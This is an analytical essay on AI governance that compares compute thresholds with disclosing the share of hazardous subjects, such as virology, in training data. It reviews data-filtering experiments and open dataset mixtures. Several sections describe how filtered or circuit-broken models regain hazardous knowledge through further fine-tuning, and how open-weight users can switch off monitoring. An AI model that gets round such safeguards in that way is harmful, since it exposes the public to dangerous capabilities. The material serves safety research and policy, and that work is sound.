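# Disclosing what AI models are trained on as a risk signal alongside compute thresholds

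## What compute thresholds measure and what they leave out

Most governments that regulate advanced artificial intelligence use a compute threshold to decide which models deserve close attention. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model falls under extra legal duties. Governments count that computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The count is the same whether a developer trains a model on virology papers or on cookbooks.

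Disclosing training data could fill part of that gap. A developer would report the training mixture, which is the proportion of each kind of data in the training set, and in particular how much of it concerns hazardous subjects. These are fields in which detailed knowledge could help someone cause mass harm, such as parts of virology and chemistry, or offensive security (breaking into computer systems). How much this disclosure would add depends on how much can already be inferred from the compute figure.

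### How a training run adds up

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. Software splits a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. At every step, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that training can change, to make the token that actually follows more probable.

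The computation this takes depends, roughly, on two quantities:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 in the formula is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each training token. To predict one token, the computer uses each parameter about once, in one multiplication and one addition, for 2 operations. It then runs the calculation backwards to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations and adds 4. The estimate leaves out some smaller terms, but it is close enough to compare a model with regulatory thresholds, which are set at powers of ten. A token counts each time it passes through the model, so training on the same text twice doubles its contribution. The formula does not depend on what the text is about.

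### Why regulators chose compute

Heim and Koessler (2024) give the fullest defence of the choice in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Part of their case is that a developer can estimate training compute before training begins, from the planned size of the model and the dataset. Developers have good reason to estimate it carefully, because the largest runs occupy tens of thousands of chips. A regulator can therefore impose duties that apply during training, such as protecting the model against theft, which a test of the finished model would come too late to trigger.

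Training compute is also hard to manipulate. With the same methods, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model, which mostly defeats the purpose of evading a threshold. Companies that rent out chips can see how much compute a customer uses without seeing the customer's code or data. Training costs also rise with compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 prices, renting the chips costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and about $70 million for one of 10^26, so thresholds at these levels exclude universities and small firms.

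Outsiders could detect a developer's use of compute, but regulators have so far done little checking. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), existing rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, and no jurisdiction has set up an independent technical means of confirming them. The paper also lists ways around a threshold, including distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, and splitting a training run across reporting boundaries.

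Heim and Koessler treat training compute as a very crude proxy for risk. It correlates with a model's average prediction error, which correlates with capabilities, which in turn correlate with risk, but each of these correlations is loose. They want regulators to use compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer study, then decide which safeguards a model needs based on tests of its capabilities. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) reach the same position in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

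### The thresholds as they stand

The EU has the lowest general threshold. Article 51 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and presumes that any trained with more than 10^25 FLOP have "high impact capabilities". The Act classes such a model as a systemic-risk model, and its provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure, unless the provider can show that the model poses no systemic risk. *Beyond Training* (2026), published in September, still gives 10^25 FLOP as the EU threshold. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the Act for general-purpose models, has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

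California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and reserves the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26 but takes effect only on 1 January 2027, so at the end of 2026 only the European and Californian thresholds are in force. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a federal threshold of 10^26 in 2023, along with a much lower one for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

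### What the critics object to

Some objections concern the number itself. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, points out that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over a larger or smaller figure. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as more models exceed it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. European law requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes it necessary. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. However, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold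 among the Commission's plans for the year.

It is not obvious whether compute thresholds should rise or fall as algorithms improve. Better algorithms let a developer reach a given level of ability with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. They also put any given threshold within reach of more and smaller developers, which Heim and Koessler note is a reason to raise it.

A deeper objection is that compute is becoming a less reliable guide to ability. In Hooker's examples from open models of 2024, the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 easily outperformed Falcon, which has 180 billion parameters. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best scores from models of 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from an average of about 39% to about 77% in two years. She credits better training methods and better data. If a developer removes duplicates and poor text, the model needs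 fewer tokens to reach the same performance, and by the formula above fewer tokens mean less compute. A developer can thus improve a model while reducing the compute that counts toward a threshold.

Hooker also objects that the count misses improvements made after pretraining. Techniques such as teaching a model to follow instructions or use tools can improve it as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, while adding little to the total. *Beyond Training* raises the same objection about the compute a model uses to answer questions, which none of the regimes it reviews covers.

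Heim and Koessler reply that efficiency gains are ordinary progress rather than evasion, because they arrive gradually and affect everyone. They also argue that a first filter need not be precise, and that Hooker neglects this use of compute thresholds. The two sides are closer on remedies than their tone suggests, since Hooker would keep compute as one part of a broader index. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some researchers support well-executed compute thresholds, some would avoid them, and some would accept them only in combination with measures closer to the risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats any threshold as a compromise between what should trigger scrutiny and what a regulator can measure.

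### Data as a second signal

The critics often mention data, but Hooker does not propose regulating by it. She recommends a threshold that changes as the field advances, so that the top 5 to 10 percent of models each year receive scrutiny, and an index that combines compute with benchmarks chosen for particular risks. She is wary of rules that depend on the mix of training data, because a developer could keep biological data just under half of the total to escape a stricter limit for biological models.

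Heim and Koessler consider training data as one of eleven possible metrics in a ranking they call a first pass.

| Metric | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | External verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | High |
| Amount and quality of training data | Medium | Medium | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Model capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | Medium |

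Heim and Koessler rate data as equal to compute in its correlation with risk but worse on practical grounds. Their rating covers the amount and general quality of the data, but not its subject matter. They add that compute already indirectly measures the amount of data, but not its quality. When they pair compute with another measure, they choose capability evaluations or the number of users.

*Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to proposing that developers disclose training data as a risk signal. Gupta and colleagues argue that risk depends on the combination of a model with particular data. For example, a multi-trillion-parameter model trained only on Shakespeare might never be able to reason about chemical weapons. Their evidence includes image models, where one with 170 million parameters scored 81.7 on a standard test of outlining objects in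 pictures, against 73.4 for a model with 3 billion. They suggest that developers document the datasets they use and apply a standard classification of "risky information" to each, as a first estimate of what a model could retrieve or work out. This is close to reporting hazardous subjects, but they don't specify a share or amount to report, and they present data mainly as a better basis for regulation than compute, rather than as a second signal alongside it.

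A later approach to scoring training data, *Smart Data Portfolios* (2025), instead rates datasets for governance risk, meaning uncertain licences, missing consent records and exposure of personal information. A collection of virology papers with its licences and consent records in order would rate as low risk. The EU AI Act lists the quality and quantity of training data among the criteria the Commission may use to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, but it does not single out hazardous subjects.

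### Two models compared

Two hypothetical models illustrate what compute thresholds leave out. Model A has 70 billion parameters and is trained on 15 trillion tokens, 0.05% of them about virology. Model B has 7 billion parameters and is trained on 300 billion tokens, 20% of them about virology.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 7 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 300 billion |
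| Training compute | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Virology share | 0.05% | 20% |
| Virology tokens | 7.5 billion | 60 billion |

Model A is realistic in size, since Gupta and colleagues list the same compute estimate, 6.3 × 10^24, for Meta's open model Llama-3-70B. Model A took about 500 times as much computation to train as Model B, yet Model B was trained on eight times as much virology text. Both fall below the European threshold, Model A narrowly and Model B by a factor of almost 800. If Model A's developer multiplied its virology text tenfold and cut an equal amount of other text, the compute figure would not change.

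This does not make Model B the more dangerous model. To help someone carry out a harmful project, a model must follow long instructions, combine facts from several fields and notice mistakes, and those abilities come largely from scale and general text. Gupta and colleagues conjecture that a model must first be large enough to become fluent, after which better data brings the larger gains. If they are right, a high virology share should worry a regulator most in a model that is already large, so the regulator needs the compute figure to interpret the share.

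The measure that developers watch most closely during pretraining would not reveal the difference either. They track the loss, a number for how badly the model predicts the next token, averaged over all tokens. Each subject contributes in proportion to its share:

average loss = sum over subjects of (subject share × loss on that subject)

Suppose Model A's loss on virology text falls from 2.0 to 1.0. In the usual units, that means the probability it typically gives to the correct token rises from about 14% to about 37%, a very large gain. But virology has a weight of only 0.0005 in Model A's average loss, so the average falls by 0.0005, for example from 2.0000 to 1.9995, and nobody reading it would notice. In Model B, where the weight is 0.2, the same gain would lower the average by 0.2. This matters for compute thresholds because the scaling laws behind them, which relate computation to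 performance, predict average loss. Hooker notes that researchers have shown these laws to hold only for average loss, not for particular abilities.

Because training minimises average error, a model learns common patterns first and rare ones late, and Hooker reports that the gains from a much larger model show up most in the rare material. Model A would probably learn more from each virology token than Model B does. A compute figure therefore gives some indication of how much specialised knowledge a model has, but not of which fields that knowledge covers.

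A useful disclosure also needs both the share of virology text and the total number of training tokens, so that a regulator can multiply them to get the absolute amount. The same 0.05% share means 7.5 billion virology tokens in Model A and only 150 million in a model with Model B's token count. Model A would match Model B's 60 billion with a share of just 0.4%. The disclosure may need to count repeated text too. Sixty billion tokens is about 7.5 million papers of 8,000 tokens each, and a developer could probably reach that total only by repeating documents or generating synthetic ones. Gupta and colleagues point to research in which models memorised unusual or duplicated passages more readily than average ones, so a low share or even a tiny amount does not rule out dangerous detail.

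Researchers often call the fraction of training tokens about a subject its "domain share", which regularly causes confusion because "domain" also means a website address such as example.com. "Subject share" is a clearer name for the fraction, and "internet domain name" for the address. A list of the websites a developer copied from is not enough to work out subject shares, because one university's website may hold both virology lectures and poetry, and virology papers are scattered over thousands of sites.

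### Informative, verifiable, acceptable

The value of a disclosure rule depends on whether the disclosures it requires are informative, verifiable and acceptable. A disclosure is *informative* if it improves predictions of dangerous capability beyond what compute and model size already allow. It is *verifiable* if someone other than the developer can check it at a reasonable cost, without taking the developer's word for the underlying data. It is *acceptable* if developers can supply it without giving up trade secrets or risking lawsuits so serious that they would rather fight the rule, and if publishing it would not help someone build a dangerous model.

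Compute is a baseline for judging how informative, verifiable and acceptable a disclosure is. Even defenders of compute thresholds concede that compute is only weakly informative about risk. It is verifiable in principle because cloud companies can meter it, although regulators mostly rely on what developers tell them. Disclosing it is fairly acceptable to developers because the total number of operations reveals little about how a model works. Even so, Gupta and colleagues observed in 2024 that most well-known commercial models had no published compute figure. A training mixture reveals far more about a developer's method, so it needs to be more informative about risk to justify disclosing it.

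## Experiments that change the training data and hold compute fixed

If the training mixture helps predict dangerous capability, two models trained with the same compute on different data should differ in that capability. Researchers can test this through data filtering, which means removing chosen material before training. They train one model on the original data and another on the filtered data, with the same architecture and number of tokens, and compare their answers to questions about the removed subject. Because both models use the same compute, a difference in their answers comes from the data.

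### Hazardous biology in a 6.9-billion-parameter model

The most detailed experiment of this kind is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens per model. The first 500 billion tokens were English web text. The last 50 billion were for annealing, a final stage in which developers use better and more specialised text. Half of the annealing text was more web pages, about 30% was academic writing and about 20% was examples of following instructions. One run took about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a three-hundredth of the European threshold. This is higher than the 2.3 × 10^22 given by the usual formula because the training software repeated some calculations to save memory.

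Their filter has two steps. In the first, a simple program searches every document for telltale terms and passes any document with fewer than two of them. To build the list of terms, the researchers started with scientific papers that the makers of a public test of weapons-related knowledge had collected as examples of material to remove. A language model picked out the technical terms in about 15,000 of these papers, then reviewed them and kept those relevant to biological risk. The researchers dropped terms that were also common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. About 92% of the 410 million documents in the main stage passed, as did about 91% of those in the annealing stage.

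In the second step, a small classifier scored each document the search had flagged for how likely it was to contain hazardous biology. The researchers had trained the classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents. They removed flagged documents that scored above a cut-off and kept the rest. They could also skip this step and remove everything the search flagged. This one-step filter removed 8.42% of documents in the main stage and 9.36% in annealing, while the two-step filter removed only 4.96% of the annealing documents. Even the filter that used the most compute added less than 1% to the compute of a training run. The filtered models went through part of the remaining data a second time, so every model still trained on 550 billion tokens.

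O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-choice questions about biology related to weapons. The questions are meant to indicate hazardous knowledge without being dangerous in themselves. Guessing at random gives 25%, but always choosing the longest answer gives 46%, so a high score may reflect test-taking tricks. The researchers therefore discarded 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly without seeing the question, which left 868. They also ran a "cloze" version of the test, which never shows the model the four options side by side. The researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer and count the most probable one as its choice.

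They then tried every combination of the one-step and two-step filters in the two stages. The figures below are percentages of correct answers. The general average combines MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects, with three tests of common sense and reading.

| Filter in main stage | Filter in annealing | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, cloze | MMLU | General average |
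|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| One-step | One-step | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| One-step | Two-step | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Two-step | Two-step | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
| Two-step | One-step | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

The unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance on the multiple-choice questions, and the filtered models scored 9 to 12 points above it, so filtering removed between a third and a half of the measurable knowledge. On the cloze version, the filtered models scored within two points of chance. Filtering barely changed general scores, and three of the four filtered models did slightly better on average than the unfiltered one. The five models had the same size and compute but differed substantially in hazardous knowledge, which is direct evidence that the training mixture carries information that the compute figure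 lacks.

The evidence is limited because the unfiltered model was weak. The team stopped training it once it reached 50% on the full set of hazardous questions and used the rest of the budget for filtering. The test also measures recall of facts, while a person planning an attack would need help with laboratory work and long sequences of steps. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP-Bio does not directly measure a model's ability to help with these tasks.

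O'Brien and colleagues then tested how long the effect would last by training the finished models further on papers about hazardous biology, for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models protected by the best existing alternatives. One alternative, circuit breaking, adjusts a finished model so that it scrambles its own processing of hazardous text. It did about as well as filtering on the initial tests, but further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change.

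This durability gives regulators a reason to look at training data as well as test results. A model with circuit breaking can score about the same at release as a model trained on filtered data, even though it still holds the knowledge that the filtered model never acquired. The difference matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and train them further. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a large amount of training in absolute terms, but they suggest that finding good data may be the harder part for an attacker, since the material behind the WMDP tests cost more than $200,000 to produce.

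### Weapons text and medical text

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which targeted text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers compared six ways of detecting this text, including word matching and asking a large language model to judge each document, and chose a small language model trained for the task. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data, drawing the filtered data from a larger pool to keep the two datasets equal in size.

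Filtering lowered accuracy on hazardous multiple-choice questions from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). Chance is again 25%, so the margin above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, the one-third reduction that Chen and colleagues report. They found no significant loss on general knowledge, prose or code. The result points the same way as *Deep Ignorance*, but the drop is small because the unfiltered model already scored close to chance. Chen and colleagues give neither the number of parameters nor the percentage of data they removed, so their result cannot help a regulator interpret a reported share.

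The largest effects come from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). Rathi and Radford wanted to study filtering at different scales but lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they removed medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to preserve neighbouring subjects such as biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

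Rathi and Radford's main change was to filter single tokens instead of whole documents. Medical facts often appear in documents about something else, such as a news story that mentions a disease. By their classifier's count, only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. A document filter must either let such passages through or discard a lot of harmless text with them. They tried two versions of token filtering. In the first, the model reads the medical tokens as context, but training ignores its predictions of them. In the second, a placeholder replaces each medical token, so the model never sees it.

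They expressed the effect in units of compute:

slowdown = compute spent on the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the 1.8-billion-parameter model, removing tokens gave a slowdown of about 7,000, meaning that the filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing documents gave a slowdown of about 30. The token-filtered model's accuracy on two medical exams was close to chance, and its scores in unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall. Another 1.8-billion-parameter model, trained with the first version of token filtering, gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes when asked how adults catch botulism.

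The slowdown expresses the effect of filtering the training data in terms of compute, which makes it useful for judging compute thresholds. A regulator who knew only how much compute went into the filtered model would overestimate its grasp of medicine by a factor of thousands. However, the slowdown is based on prediction error on medical articles, and it does not translate into a known loss of practical ability.

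### Whether the results hold for larger models

All of these models are far smaller than the ones that compute thresholds are meant to cover, and the newer experiments are smaller than *Deep Ignorance*. Rathi and Radford found that as their models grew, filtering worked better and the advantage of filtering tokens over documents increased. They warn that the trend could reverse, because a large enough model might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages a filter misses or from examples in a user's prompt. They therefore call for experiments beyond 7 billion parameters.

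*DETER* (2026) tests a different method, suppression, on medical knowledge in models of up to about 1 billion parameters. During pretraining, the developer adds steps that make the model worse at predicting medical text. The paper predicts that filtering will matter more at scale, because a larger model might have room to satisfy the suppression steps while still learning medicine from ordinary training. It does not claim that its results extend to larger models or to truly hazardous subjects. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also lists as an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

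The companies that train the largest models may already have some of the missing evidence, which they could supply if a disclosure rule required it. OpenAI has said that it filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for its open-weight model. But Stella Biderman, who came up with the idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies reveal almost nothing about pretraining, for competitive reasons and because of copyright risk. O'Brien and colleagues found that several developers mentioned filtering but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result. Comparing these companies' models would be harder than comparing matched pairs, because commercial models differ in many ways besides their data.

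### From filtered models to a reported share

A regulator told that 0.05% of a model's training tokens concern virology needs to know what to expect from that model. Ideally, a dose-response curve would show how much hazardous knowledge a model gains as the subject's share rises. Most of the experiments provide only two points, one for unfiltered data and one for filtered data.

In *Deep Ignorance*, the four filtered models each averaged between 29.9% and 31.0% across the two hazardous-biology tests, even though the one-step filter removed almost twice as many annealing documents as the two-step filter. Past a certain point, then, removing more text made little difference. O'Brien and colleagues also released a model trained on much more lightly filtered data, with just 0.94% of the main-stage documents removed, but left it out of their comparison of filters. Its score would have shown whether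 removing a small, well-chosen portion of the data achieves most of the effect.

The percentages that O'Brien and colleagues report also describe how many documents the filter removed, not what share of the training data covered a subject. Many of the removed documents were harmless, since fewer than half of those that the word search caught in one test were about hazardous biology. Nobody measured how much hazardous text the unfiltered model had trained on, so even this experiment cannot show how a model's score relates to the share of such text in its training data.

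Rathi and Radford come closest to a curve relating training data to capability, in three experiments that filtered medical text out of the training data of models with up to 521 million parameters. In the first, they varied how strict the filter was, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Stricter filters made the models worse at medicine and somewhat worse at everything else. In the second, they mislabelled some tokens at random, so that medical text leaked into the training data. Even a slight increase in errors made an accurate filter much less effective, while further errors made less difference to a poor one. In the third, they delayed the filter, and starting it 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective.

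The leaked text and the delayed filter both suggest that a model learns more from the first portion of text about a subject than from later portions. If this pattern in medicine also holds for hazardous subjects, going from no virology text to a little would matter more than going from a moderate share to a large one. A disclosure form with a single box for "below 1%" would then hide the range that regulators most need to see. The evidence is indirect, because the mislabelling also removed some harmless text, and the delay changed both when the model saw medical text and how much it saw.

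In a 2023 paper on rare knowledge in language models, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues counted how many pretraining documents were relevant to each of a large number of trivia questions. Models answered a question more accurately when more of their training documents were relevant to it. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer questions with little support in the data. Their result concerns single facts, whereas a subject's share of the training data averages over thousands of them.

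Small amounts of data can also teach a model something broader than a fact. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, picked up basic French from English documents that contained occasional French phrases. Counting French documents would have missed these phrases, and counting French tokens would have given a very small number. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on advanced AI, concludes that researchers do not yet fully understand how the contents of training data relate to the abilities models gain from them.

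### The amount or the share

In each of these experiments, the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of tokens. Removing hazardous text therefore reduced its amount and its share of the training data by the same proportion, so the results cannot show which of the two matters.

Other evidence points to the amount of relevant training data rather than its share. Kandpal and colleagues related accuracy to the number of relevant documents. O'Brien and colleagues also tested other open models on their 868 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Their own unfiltered model scored 43.0%, while the similarly sized OLMo-2 7B scored 58.3% and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 64.6%. They attribute most of the gap to the other models' much larger training sets and additional tuning. No one has published matching subject shares for these models, so a difference in mixture could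 also explain some of it. Still, the gap between their unfiltered model and Llama is more than twice as large as the gap from filtering, and a regulator who saw only the shares could easily have ranked these models wrongly.

Separating the effect of virology's share of the training data from the effect of the number of virology tokens would require a grid of models. Researchers could train some with the same virology share on different total numbers of tokens, and others with the same number of virology tokens in datasets of different sizes, then repeat this at several model sizes. The pretraining runs for *Deep Ignorance* cost $476,000 in total, so a public institute could probably pay for a modest grid at that scale, though not at the scale of systemic-risk models. Until someone runs this experiment, a disclosure should include both the share and the total number of tokens.

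The share of training data that a developer reports for a subject also depends on whether it counts documents or tokens, and either count would be honest. Rathi and Radford's document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical.

The stage of training also matters. Academic papers made up about 23% of the annealing tokens in *Deep Ignorance* but only about 2% of all 550 billion tokens. Most of the annealing documents the filters removed were academic papers or web pages. If a disclosure rule covered only the main stage, a developer could comply without reporting the most specialised text.

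A model may process text during training without learning its subject. In one version of Rathi and Radford's method, the model reads medical tokens but training ignores its predictions of them. In the method that *DETER* tests, the developer gives the model medical text to make it worse at medicine. A simple token count would show a substantial medical share in both cases, even though the developer was trying to keep the model ignorant of medicine. A reporting form could avoid this by asking for the tokens that the model learned to predict and listing any text used for suppression separately.

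Counting training text by subject also doesn't distinguish true text from false text. O'Brien and colleagues mixed deliberately wrong biology documents into the annealing data, expecting this to weaken the model's hazardous knowledge further, but it often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

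### Hazardous knowledge outside the subject's own texts

The share of training data on a subject is most informative where the capability depends on precise facts about that subject. Filtering appears to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model can produce toxic language or agree to a harmful request without knowing any rare facts, so removing examples of that behaviour does little to stop it. They say scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, so a model trained without them has little to draw on.

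It is unclear how much removing offensive security text would limit a model's ability to find software flaws. Finding them requires some specialist knowledge, but also general programming skill, which a model learns from ordinary code. None of the experiments removed offensive security text, and O'Brien and colleagues used it as an example of text that their biology classifier should leave alone. A low reported share of security text might therefore be much weaker evidence of safety than a low share of virology text.

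Even in biology, some of a model's ability may come from harmless documents. Rathi and Radford trained their classifier to find tokens related to medical knowledge, but they note that other tokens may also improve medical ability. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* asks whether models can acquire dangerous capabilities from data that a filter has approved, and how much data that would take. If they can, a share of zero would not show that a model was safe.

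### Capability gained after pretraining

A pretraining share describes a model at the end of its first stage of training, but developers and users can add knowledge later. The simplest way is to put the information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. With the abstract, the filtered models answered well, much like the unfiltered one. A model that can search the web could find such passages itself. Kandpal and colleagues had found that looking up documents makes a model's accuracy depend less on how often a fact appeared in its training data.

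How much this weakens the value of a reported share is debatable. O'Brien and colleagues reason that if the information is easy to search for, a person could find it without the model, so the model adds limited help. That is less convincing for scattered or highly technical material, which the model could select and explain. Rathi and Radford add that a model without the knowledge would have to reason at length about the subject before answering, which would give monitoring software more text in which to detect a dangerous request. This helps only where the developer runs the model on its own computers, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch the monitoring off.

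Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, is another route, and its data hardly shows in the overall mixture. The 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used equal about 0.055% of their pretraining total, so a single figure for all training would hide them. Filtering is also partly reversible. O'Brien and colleagues found that some attacks defeated every safeguard they tested, and *DETER* and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) both report that later training can restore filtered knowledge fairly easily. A disclosure meant to describe the released model would have to cover fine-tuning data separately, with its own token count and subject shares. For open-weight models, even that would not cover the training that other people do after release.

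In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The model writes much of the text itself, so there may be no fixed collection of documents whose subjects a developer could count. Rathi and Radford think that training after pretraining mostly brings out abilities the model already has. If so, the pretraining share would keep most of its value. But Hooker credits later techniques with gains, which suggests that they matter in practice even if they build on what pretraining supplied. The filtering experiments cannot settle the question because none tested whether reinforcement learning on hazardous tasks would make up for the missing text. For this stage, a regulator would learn more from a list of the kinds of task and the number of attempts than from a subject share.

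A developer who distills a new model, training it on the outputs of an older one, may describe the data only as "synthetic". A classifier could still count any outputs that concern virology, but the new model's knowledge also depends on what the older model had learned. Rathi and Radford cite work in which a new model was trained on the outputs of a model whose hazardous knowledge had been suppressed. The new model performed about as well as one trained only on harmless data. A model with its hazardous knowledge intact would presumably pass on more of it. Disclosure for a distilled model would therefore need to name the older model and give that model's training mixture too.

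One developer can also produce several models from nearly the same pretraining run. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users, such as vetted biologists, a version with the missing knowledge restored. They expect that the developer could add the knowledge back without starting again, because most of the effect of filtering comes early in training. The two versions would use almost the same compute, and a single report of the pretraining mixture could cover both, even though only one could answer the hazardous questions. The duty to report would therefore have to apply to each version a developer releases, including those offered only to selected users.

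## Measuring subject shares in openly released training data

Web pages do not come with subject labels, so a developer must be able to measure how much of its training data concerns virology before it can report the share. Commercial developers already do some measuring of this kind. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models briefly mentions using classifiers to reduce over-represented text. Meta did not release the data, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement.

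The best test cases are the few models whose developers publish all their training data. One is Olmo 3, a family of language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ai2 collected, labelled and mixed the data.

### Before and after mixing

Most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ai2 started with 252.6 billion documents. Simple rules removed pages that were too short, too long, repetitive or not in English, which left about 38.7 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A classifier then assigned each remaining page one of 24 topics, and a second classifier scored each page for quality.

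Ai2 changed the natural proportions of these pages before training. It discarded the lowest-scoring 40% of each topic and repeated the best pages up to seven times. To choose the topic proportions, it trained small models on different mixtures, about five per category, and used their test results to predict the best mixture. The chosen mixture contains far more science, mathematics and software development than the web does.

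Ai2 calls the cleaned collection "the pool" and the data it used for training "the mix". Both also include academic papers, code and a few smaller sources.

| Source | Tokens in pool | Share of pool | Tokens in mix | Share of mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 8.14 trillion | 87.4% | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 10.4% | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Code | 137 billion | 1.5% | 409 billion | 6.9% |
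| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 0.37% | 152 billion | 2.6% |
| Papers with typeset formulas | 21.4 billion | 0.23% | 50.8 billion | 0.86% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 0.04% | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |
| Total | 9.31 trillion | 100% | 5.93 trillion | 100% |

Mathematical web pages make up 0.37% of the pool and 2.6% of the mix, a sevenfold difference, and a developer could truthfully report either figure. The mix is the better basis for a disclosure because it is what the model trained on. The number of distinct tokens is also worth reporting, since Ettinger and colleagues cite research showing that a model learns much less from a document after a few repetitions.

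Whether shares are measured in tokens or documents matters even more for academic papers. Papers average about 9,600 tokens, compared with about 840 for a web page, so they make up 10.4% of the pool's tokens but only 1% of its documents. If hazardous biology appears mostly in papers, counting documents would understate its share roughly tenfold.

After pretraining, Ai2 trained the models on another 100 billion tokens from a different mixture, much of it synthetic mathematics, code and questions with answers. It then trained them on a set of long documents. Ai2 stopped pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model at about 5.5 trillion tokens, so the two Olmo 3 models did not train on exactly the same amount of the pretraining mix.

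Ettinger and colleagues show the topic shares before and after mixing only in a chart, but Ai2 released both datasets, so anyone can count the topics. On the web page for *Dolma 3 Pool*, Ai2 warns that the pool is not the data used to train the models and directs readers to the separate release of the mix. Counting topics in the pool would therefore give the wrong shares for the training data.

### Sorting the web into 24 topics

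The topics come from WebOrganizer, a tool that Wettig and colleagues built to describe large collections of web pages. They reviewed existing web directories, drafted a short list of topics and revised the definitions after seeing how a large language model applied them. They decided against using internet domain names as categories because a sample of 200 billion tokens contained 14.7 million domains with no more than 1,000 documents each.

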